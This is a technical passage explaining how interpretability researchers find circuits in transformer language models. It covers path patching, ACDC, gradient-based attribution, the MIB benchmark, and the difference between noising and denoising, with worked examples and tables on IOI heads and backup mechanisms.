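Path patching, the method that Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, takes four runs. To test whether head 8.10 influences the Name Movers' queries, for example, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the three-name donor prompt and save the output of 8.10.
2. Run it on the Mary-and-John prompt and save the outputs of all the heads.
3. Run the Mary-and-John prompt again with 8.10 set to its donor output and every other head clamped. The MLPs recompute. Save the queries that the Name Movers would compute from this altered stream.
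4. Run the same prompt once more, replace only the Name Movers' queries with the saved ones, and let everything later respond. Record the logit difference.

The interventions on heads in step 3 are all hard. Step 4 is a hard intervention on the Name Movers' queries but a soft one on each Name Mover as a whole, because its keys and values still depend on the prompt. The inserted queries come from a network with one head in the donor state and the rest in the original state, so perhaps no prompt would produce them.

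Head 8.10 gets an arrow to the Name Movers if the logit difference changes substantially on average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A head that changed the Name Movers' queries but not the logit difference would get no arrow. Wang and colleagues mostly picked the heads whose effects stood out. For the Backup Name Movers, they used a cutoff of 2%, which they call arbitrary.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use the technique to test a complete hypothesis about which routes from input to output matter. The original prompt supplies the input to those routes, and a donor prompt supplies the input to all the others. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream, this means giving each route its own copy of the input:

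output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = max(0, a − 2). The original prompt has input 1 and output 4, and the donor has input 0 and output 0. To test the claim that the route through both layers is unimportant, the researcher sets only x₃ to 0, and the output falls from 4 to 3. This drop of 1 is a version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. It is 25% of the total effect of 4, so the claim explains the other 75%.

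A hypothesis has to describe routes in groups because there are too many to list. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can go through one of the 12 attention heads or bypass them all, then go through the MLP or bypass it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹² routes through the 12 layers, or about 95 quadrillion, even without distinguishing token positions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they restricted each input of the induction heads to the routes this account requires. Restricting only the values explained 64% of the heads' effect on the model's loss, restricting only the queries explained 49%, and restricting only the keys explained 53%. Restricting all three together explained only 28%. Adding routes through first-layer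 heads that attend to the same position to the graph raised this to 49%.

### ACDC

Path patching leaves the researcher to decide what to test next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It measures each candidate circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, a number that is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The researcher chooses a threshold τ, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

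1. Start with the full computation graph and save every activation from the donor prompts.
2. Visit the components in reverse order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, test the incoming arrows one at a time by replacing what the arrow carries with its donor value.
4. If the KL divergence rises by less than τ, leave the arrow cut during all later tests. Otherwise, restore it.

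Each test is the single-arrow intervention described earlier, which is soft for the receiving component. But the cuts accumulate, and once the algorithm has cut every arrow into a component, that component receives only donor values and produces its donor output, as it would under a hard intervention.

### A four-node example

A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Two heads, A and B, both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the donor. An MLP, M, and the output Y follow the equations

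M = min(1, A + B)

Y = 3M + A + 0.2B

On the clean prompt, M is 1 and Y is 4.2. All five possible arrows are real, since each variable appears in the equation of every variable it points to. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use the distance of Y from 4.2 instead of the KL divergence and set τ = 0.5.

| Arrow tested | Y with the arrow cut | Distance before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M → Y | 1.2 | 0, then 3.0 | Keep |
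| B → Y | 4.0 | 0, then 0.2 | Cut |
| A → Y | 3.0 | 0.2, then 1.2 | Keep |
| B → M | 4.0 | 0.2, then 0.2 | Cut |
| A → M | 1.0 | 0.2, then 3.2 | Keep |

B disappears from the circuit because A alone is enough to keep M at 1, so cutting B → M changes nothing. After that cut, A → M becomes essential. If the algorithm tested A → M first, it would cut A → M and keep B → M instead. Both circuits give Y = 4.0, so which one the algorithm finds depends only on the order of the tests.

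Conmy and colleagues found the same behaviour in a tiny transformer built to contain such an OR gate, where either input is enough. The order also matters in trained models. On an induction task, ACDC found better circuits when it went through each layer's heads in increasing order of index.

The threshold also affects which edges ACDC keeps. With τ = 0.1, it would keep B → Y. ACDC applies the threshold to the increase at each step, not to the total, so the small increases from many removed edges can still add up to a large change.

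### Estimating patches from gradients

ACDC needs a new run for every arrow it tests. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues report times from eight minutes to several hours on one processor, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For an arrow from u to v, with clean output u and donor output u′, the first-order formula is

effect ≈ (u′ − u) · ∇ᵥ

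where ∇ᵥ is the gradient of the output metric with respect to v's input on the clean run. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every arrow in the graph. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, keep the arrows with the largest absolute scores. Nobody actually carries out the interventions, and an arrow means that a straight-line prediction of its effect is large.

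Attribution patching can estimate the effects of patches poorly. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that its estimates correlated weakly with the effects measured by exact patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Attribution patching still matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so agreement with a hand-made circuit is weak evidence that the individual estimates are right.

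The formula fails where the function has levelled off (saturated). In the example, A + B is 2 on the clean prompt, well past the point where M stops rising. The slope there is zero, so A → M and B → M both score 0. KL divergence also can't be used as the metric, because it is at its minimum on the clean run, where all its gradients are zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients. They blend the donor and clean prompts' embeddings in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

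effect ≈ (u′ − u) · (average of ∇ᵥ over the blends)

If A and B rise together from 0 to 1 as the blend moves from donor to clean, M rises for the first half and then stays flat. Its average slope is 0.5, and since Y contains 3M, both arrows score 1.5. With the five blends that Hanna and colleagues use, both scores would be 1.2.

| Arrow | Exact single patch | ACDC, B tested first | ACDC, A tested first | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
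|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → Y | 3.0 | Keep | Keep | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A → Y | 1.0 | Keep | Keep | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B → Y | 0.2 | Cut | Cut | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A → M | 0 | Keep | Cut | 0 | 1.5 |
| B → M | 0 | Cut | Keep | 0 | 1.5 |

Only integrated gradients gives a high score to both arrows into M, because its blends change A and B at the same time. But the score of 1.5 is not a better estimate of the effect of a single patch, which is 0. The blended embeddings do not correspond to any text, so the method also uses gradients from states that no prompt produces.

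Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those found with plain attribution patching, and clearly more faithful on some tasks. Both methods' circuits still shared most of their components with circuits from exact patching, so Hanna and colleagues warn against using overlap to judge faithfulness.

*AtP* (2024) gives cancellation as another reason attribution patching misses important components. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

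Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch. Writing δ for the change in the activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, they add a term for curvature:

effect ≈ ∇ · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between that and the curvature of the whole network, and correcting an MLP neuron's score with its own curvature left errors of more than 750%. Their correction uses the whole network's curvature and needs one additional backward pass. Researchers can compare its size with the first-order estimate to find unreliable scores and correct only those. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It would still miss A → M, because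 the curvature there is also zero, and even a perfect estimate of the single patch would be 0.

### Learning which components to keep

Another family of methods alters every component at once and learns by gradient descent how much of each to keep. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies the soft interpolation from the earlier table to each component, with weight α on the component's own value and 1 − α on its donor value. At each training step, the method picks a random budget k, sets the α values to add up to k, and adjusts the components' scores to preserve the model's original behaviour. Training on every budget produces a single ranking of components, from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size.

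The final circuits are then tested with hard choices, since each component or arrow is either fully kept or fully replaced. <br>

### How this differs from causal discovery

ACDC removes arrows from a full graph whose order is already known, like the pruning step of an order-based causal discovery algorithm. To test arrows, it measures changes in a single quantity at the output, whereas the PC algorithm tests for independences among all the variables.

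In the four-node example, B → Y is a real arrow, and an independence test with enough data would detect it if A, B and M varied separately. ACDC cuts it because 0.2 is below the threshold. ACDC would also cut an arrow with a large effect on its receiver if later components cancelled that effect before it reached the output. One component can therefore influence another even when the circuit has no arrow between them.

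Under its usual assumptions and with perfect information about independences, the PC algorithm returns the same equivalence class regardless of the order in which it tests pairs. ACDC's result can depend on the order even when every measurement is exact, as it does for A → M and B → M. ACDC also returns only one graph, without indicating that another would have passed the same tests.

### Recovering circuits that are already known

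Conmy and colleagues first tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. One was for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 arrows. All 68 were in the circuit worked out by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

On IOI, one ACDC run found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The Negative Name Movers appeared only at a much lower threshold, in a graph of 443 arrows that also included heads outside the published circuit. When the metric was the logit difference, ACDC did not find the Negative Name Movers at any threshold, because cutting their arrows improves the score.

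Conmy and colleagues summarised performance over all thresholds with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 when a method perfectly separates circuit arrows from the rest and about 0.5 for random guessing. ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on Greater-Than when it used donor activations and KL divergence.

These scores are no more reliable than the hand-made graphs used as the correct answers. Because the published IOI graph connects groups of heads and omits the MLPs, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added all the connections with MLPs, which gave 1,041 arrows. Many of these arrows had never been tested individually, so ACDC's score could fall when it correctly left one out. The original circuit also came from patching, so a high score partly shows that two patching procedures agree.

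Compiled networks avoid this problem because their correct graph is known from the start. Tracr is a program that converts a short algorithm, such as reversing a list, into the weights of a transformer. On two Tracr networks, ACDC with zero ablation recovered every arrow and no others at any threshold above zero, which means that cutting the unneeded arrows had no effect. In a trained network, small effects are common throughout. With the same zero ablation and the task's own metric, ACDC's AUC on IOI was 0.45, no better than guessing. Failure on a compiled network would be a clear warning, but a perfect score shows that the procedure works when irrelevant parts have no effect, not that it will work on trained models.

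*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, with 85 transformers trained to follow the circuits of Tracr networks and one trained to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their weights come from gradient descent, like those of an ordinary model, but the training determines which heads and MLPs implement the circuit. The models are also small. The IOI model, for example, has six layers with four heads each. A large model trained only to predict text may not arrange its computation in the same way.

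### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the main public comparison of circuit-finding methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It uses GPT-2 small and models from the Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits for these, so the benchmark scores circuit faithfulness:

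f = (circuit's logit difference − baseline) / (full model's logit difference − baseline)

The baseline is the logit difference with every component ablated, so f is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for one that matches the model. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the arrows upwards, and the benchmark summarizes the results in two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. The two scores can disagree: a method whose circuits had f = 3 at every size would do very well on CPR, with a score of 3, but very badly on CMD, with a score of 2.

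One additional model was trained, as in InterpBench, to contain a known IOI circuit, so Mueller and colleagues could score the arrows directly by AUC. The table compares some of the methods.

| Method | Known circuit, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, IOI, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, IOI, CMD | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
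| Exact patching of each arrow | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the whole benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching was worse than random at recovering the known circuit, even though it performs the interventions that attribution patching only estimates and was the best method on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer prompts, and because patching arrows one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. The four-node example shows the second problem, because each arrow into M has an exact effect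 of 0 when patched alone.

The first column also shows that a good CMD guarantees little about individual arrows. On IOI in GPT-2 small, every method in the table except the one using random scores is within 0.03 of a perfect CMD, but the same methods score anywhere from 0.28 to 0.81 on the known IOI circuit.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which several teams improved on these baselines. One team averaged the scores of four methods and got the best CPR results. Another did especially well on CMD, partly by discarding arrows whose effect changed sign between random samples of the training prompts.

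By September 2026, the Matryoshka method was first on the public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer more than fivefold on average. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. They propose a second measure that rewards small circuits for choosing the right answer. Their method did about as well as integrated gradients, or better, on this measure.

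*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared the published Matryoshka circuits with those from its own method on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. It attributes Matryoshka's higher CPR mostly to overshooting. CMD penalises overshooting, and the totals of 1 − CMD were 9.1 for the new method and 1.0 for Matryoshka, out of a possible 12. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka to maximise the logit difference, so overshooting is to be expected. Which method leads the benchmark depends on whether the aim is to find the components that promote the right answer or to reproduce what the whole model does, including the parts that work against that answer.

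## Which connections does patching one component at a time miss?

In the four-node example, heads A and B both feed an MLP that needs only one of them, so cutting either arrow into the MLP alone changes nothing. In denoising, both heads start at 0 on the donor prompt, and restoring the arrow A → M alone raises M from 0 to 1 and the final output from 0 to 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive what each direction of patching measures, and their result helps explain which connections each one misses.

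### Four runs of the model

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the donor prompt and M the component to patch. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs on each prompt without patching. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt with M's donor activation inserted, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the donor prompt with M's clean activation inserted.

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

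Noising measures the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The difference between them is the interaction effect:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

For PIE the rest of the model starts from its donor state, and for NIE it starts from its clean state.

We can show the arithmetic with the version of the pill example where the term 10PG makes the pill more dangerous during pregnancy. Taking the pill is the "clean" condition, and M is the pregnancy rate.

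| | Pregnancy rate 0.05 (as with the pill) | Pregnancy rate 0.20 (as without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Women on the pill | 7.5 cases | 15 cases |
| Women off the pill | 4 cases | 10 cases |

Preventing pregnancies avoids 6 cases among women off the pill (PIE = 4 − 10 = −6) and 7.5 among women on it (NIE = 7.5 − 15 = −7.5), so INT = NIE − PIE = −1.5. The direct effect at the higher pregnancy rate is 15 − 10 = +5. PIE, the direct effect and INT add up to the total effect, −6 + 5 − 1.5 = −2.5.

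The names differ between authors. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland originally used "total indirect effect" for the quantity that noising measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that their PIE is Pearl's "natural indirect effect". PIE is "pure" only in the sense that it isolates the routes through M by holding everything that goes around M at its donor value, and another donor prompt could still give another PIE.

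### A bypass around every component

Interaction is possible in the pill example because the pill also affects thrombosis by a route that doesn't go through pregnancy. In a transformer, the residual stream provides such a route around every component. After a head adds its output h, the stream is r + h, where r contains the incoming stream and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. For an MLP, r is the stream that the MLP reads. A patch replaces h and leaves r unchanged. Later components respond nonlinearly to the sum, so the effect of changing h depends on r.

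In causal theory, a recanting witness is a variable that feeds both the route of interest and a route around it. In epidemiology, one can make it impossible to recover the effect along a single route from ordinary experiments. But a researcher with a language model can do all four runs and measure NIE, PIE and INT exactly for each pair of prompts.

### What each direction finds in a logic gate

Heimersheim and Nanda use two gates to explain the difference between noising and denoising. Suppose every input to each gate, including component A, has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the donor.

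| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, A switched off | Donor run, A switched on | Donor run | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At least two of A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching one component at a time misses both inputs of the OR gate when noising and both inputs of the AND gate when denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda expect OR structures among redundant components that work in parallel, and AND structures where a later component depends on an earlier one. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer needs both words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the two word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the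 head's output doesn't help while "Peace" is missing.

Neither direction detects the case in the last row of the table. With three inputs on, the others are still enough after one is removed, and with three off, restoring one is not enough. INT is also 0, so a zero interaction does not show that a component works independently of the others.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between the two directions to label arrows. They run a circuit-finding method both ways and keep equal numbers of arrows. An arrow that only noising finds counts as part of an AND gate, one that only denoising finds counts as part of an OR gate, and one that both find counts as additive. To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two arrows into the same component and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

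- For AND arrows, removing one had about the same effect as removing two.
- For OR arrows, removing one had little effect.
- For additive arrows, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

The OR arrows into a component came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected if OR arrows represent spare copies. AND arrows typically came from components with different functions. However, the labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the other, some additive arrows appear only there and are mislabeled as AND.

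Circuits found by both noising and denoising were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found by noising alone, but removing them from the model did more damage. Faithfulness is therefore a poor way to detect a missing OR arrow, since the circuit can do its task with one working input.

### Two rocks and one bottle

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem with an older example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so removing one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. This is overdetermination, and it corresponds to the OR gate. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

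Mueller classes backup heads as preemption. The Hydra effect is also preemption. McGrath and colleagues found it when they ablated one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect.

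Denoising solves the problem of overdetermination but not always that of preemption. The following small network, with invented numbers, shows why. A primary head N outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the donor. D is 1 on the clean prompt, which has an answer to find, and 0 on the donor, which has none. A backup head K replaces up to 70% of N's contribution, roughly the share that Heimersheim and Nanda quote for the Hydra effect:

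K = D × max(0, 0.7 − N)

Y = N + K

| Run | N | K | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, N switched off | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Donor, N switched on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Donor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For N, PIE is 1 and NIE is 0.3, so INT is −0.7. K outputs 0 in both ordinary runs, so a patch in either direction replaces 0 with 0. All three of K's scores are therefore 0, and the only evidence of K in the scores is N's INT of −0.7.

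Mueller considers preemption easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others start to matter. With overdetermination, the researcher has no clear place to look. Mueller also pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where redundant causes usually add up and each keeps some measurable effect. The OR arrows that Chen and colleagues found come close to full redundancy, though in a small model.

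Mueller's paper describes another way to miss a connection. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one component can strongly affect another without changing the output, and a method that scores patches only at the output will then miss the connection between them.

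Mueller found missed connections in how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The units were features, which are directions in the activations that a separate network had learned to pick out. An earlier circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence", with no arrows leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. This revealed a chain from features for single numbers to features for sequences of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the sampled texts more than the general mechanism. Measuring the effects of patches on intermediate components finds more real arrows, but the graph can become too large to interpret.

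### How large can the interaction be?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what controls the size of INT. Let z be the residual stream that M writes to, and let Ψ(z) be the output as a function of that stream. Between the donor and the clean prompt, M's output changes by δ_M and the bypass changes by δ_B. The four runs put the stream at the corners of a parallelogram: z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B. Then

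INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

For example, suppose z is a single number, and let Ψ(z) = z², z′ = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2. The outputs at z = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 4 and 9, so PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, NIE is 9 − 4 = 5 and INT is 5 − 1 = 4. The second derivative of z² is 2, and multiplying it by δ_M and δ_B also gives 4. Halving δ_M halves INT to 2.

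The interaction is zero if the patch or the bypass does not change, or if the two changes add up, as they do when Ψ is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum) on the parallelogram. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean values to their donor values. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected when δ_M grows and δ_B stays the same.

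Some of the curvature has nothing to do with backup heads. The final rescaling of the stream, called LayerNorm, divides the stream by its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the resulting change in a token's logit as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

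where S and S′ are the sizes before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it directly, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, with no other head doing anything.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models and found that later computation often made up for part of the loss. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to LayerNorm. A small effect from noising a head is weak evidence for a backup head, because LayerNorm's rescaling can account for part of the reduction.

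### Small shifts and full replacements

The curvature formula matters for the choice between soft and hard interventions because it implies that almost any network looks additive when the changes are small. If the changes in the component and the bypass both become ten times smaller, their effects on the output become roughly ten times smaller, but the interaction becomes about a hundred times smaller.

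In the backup example, a soft intervention that lowers N by 0.1 on the clean prompt lowers Y by 0.1 and leaves K at 0, because K responds only once N has fallen by more than 0.3. As in the earlier network with a threshold, small random shifts would give N → K a slope of 0, so the graph would omit the arrow that makes K a backup.

Replacing N completely activates K, so a researcher who records K's output as well as Y will see the arrow from N to K. But the replacement also makes N look 70% less important than it is in an undisturbed run. A small shift is therefore better for measuring what N contributes when the model is running normally, though full replacement better measures what the model loses without N.

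### How far do the two directions disagree?

To see how much this matters in trained models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads by NIE and again by PIE. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task, in GPT-2 small | What differs in the donor prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
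| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names are swapped | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | All names are new and none occurs twice | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on IOI with new names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. In those two cases, the list of important heads depends almost entirely on the direction of patching.

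In the formula, the size of the interaction depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how similar the clean and donor prompts are in meaning. But the Greater-Than prompts differ only in one two-digit number, so a small change in the text doesn't guarantee a small interaction.

The correlations also exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because they give every head equal weight. Most heads have almost no effect on the task, so their ranks are close to arbitrary. By PIE on IOI, for example, a head with an effect of 0.006 ranks 32nd of 144, and one with an effect of 0.001 ranks 62nd. Individual heads with large effects are better evidence of disagreement.

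### Which heads each direction misses

The table shows eight heads from the published IOI circuit. Each score is the average change in logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with donors in which all names are new. The ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
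| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising underranks the heads that write the answer. The four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers fall from ranks 4–12 by PIE to ranks 15–128 by NIE. The error is worse for head 9.6, one of the three main Name Movers. Removing it from a clean run raises the logit difference, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that it works against the task.

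Denoising misses the heads that prepare the answer. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads rank in the top 26 (the size of the published circuit) by NIE, but only head 5.5 does by PIE. These heads carry information about whether a name is repeated and where, and no name is repeated in the donor prompt. A signal to ignore "John" also has little effect in a run whose text contains neither "John" nor "Mary", because the signal and the names it refers to are inputs to an AND gate.

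Choosing a closer donor does not solve the problem, because the two directions can agree by missing the same heads. When the donor only swaps the names, the two rankings nearly agree, but noising leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second under noising when the donor uses new names.

Head 10.7 comes last in both rankings, so its harmful effect does not depend on the choice of direction.

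### Why compiled networks are an easy test

ACDC recovered compiled Tracr networks perfectly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They measured INT in 129 Tracr programs. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of prompts. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output.

Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the parts it needs. A component and its bypass can interact only if some later operation uses both, for example by comparing two counts. Most of these programs have no such operation, so noising and denoising give the same scores. A circuit-finding method can therefore score perfectly on Tracr networks even if it cannot handle redundant or conditional components, which trained models contain.

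### Should researchers remove the interaction?

Ranking heads by PIE would remove INT, but also most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT as a result in its own right, as epidemiologists do. They cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Averaging over both groups would hide this difference, which is the most useful finding.

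On IOI, the signs of PIE and INT sort many of the heads by role. Name Movers have a positive PIE and a negative INT. The heads that detect the repeated name have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. Negative Name Movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. Noising alone gives similar positive scores for the Name Mover 9.9 (+0.294) and the backup head 9.7 (+0.336), although their INT values are −2.281 and +0.181.

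INT does not identify which other components a head depends on. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have a negative INT and are labeled "backup", but each has about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.074, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers are not working. PIE also varies so much across prompts that its standard deviation is larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit.

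Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check what the signs meant because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles, partly by ablating whole groups of heads. Researchers studying a new circuit would not have those roles to check against. Kadu and colleagues argue that patching one site at a time usually cannot test whether a head's effect still holds when another head changes. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the separate effects of ablating each of the eleven Name Movers and Backup Name Movers add up to a 0.67 drop in logit difference, whereas ablating all eleven together lowers it by 1.30.

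## What can patching several components together settle?

Patching several components in one run can produce combinations of activations that no single patch produces. Kadu and colleagues show that the combinations an experiment produces determine which explanations of a model it can distinguish. A researcher can therefore work out these limits from the recorded activations before looking at any output.

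### Two mechanisms that agree on every single patch

Suppose component A feeds component B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Both are 0 on the clean prompt, and b = a unless B is patched. Patching only A changes b as well, so b still equals a. Patching only B leaves a at 0. The term a(b − a) is therefore zero after patching either component alone.

The model's output could follow either of two rules, Y = b or Y = b + a(b − a). Under the first, A affects the output only through B, while the second adds a direct arrow from A to the output.

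| Experiment | a | b | Y = b | Y = b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch B to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A to 1 and clamp B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Patch A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Patching one component at a time gives the same result under both rules, whatever value is inserted, so it cannot show whether the arrow from A to Y exists. Clamping and joint patching can both show this, but the joint patch needs two different donor prompts. A single donor would supply equal values for a and b, making the extra term zero again.

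Clamping also misses some terms, such as ab, which is zero in every clamped run because one of the components is always at its clean value of 0. An ordinary patch of A would reveal this term because the patch moves both a and b to 1. A researcher who ran both kinds of experiment would still miss the term ab(b − a), which is 2 in the joint patch above and zero in all the other experiments.

### How many hypotheses stay hidden?

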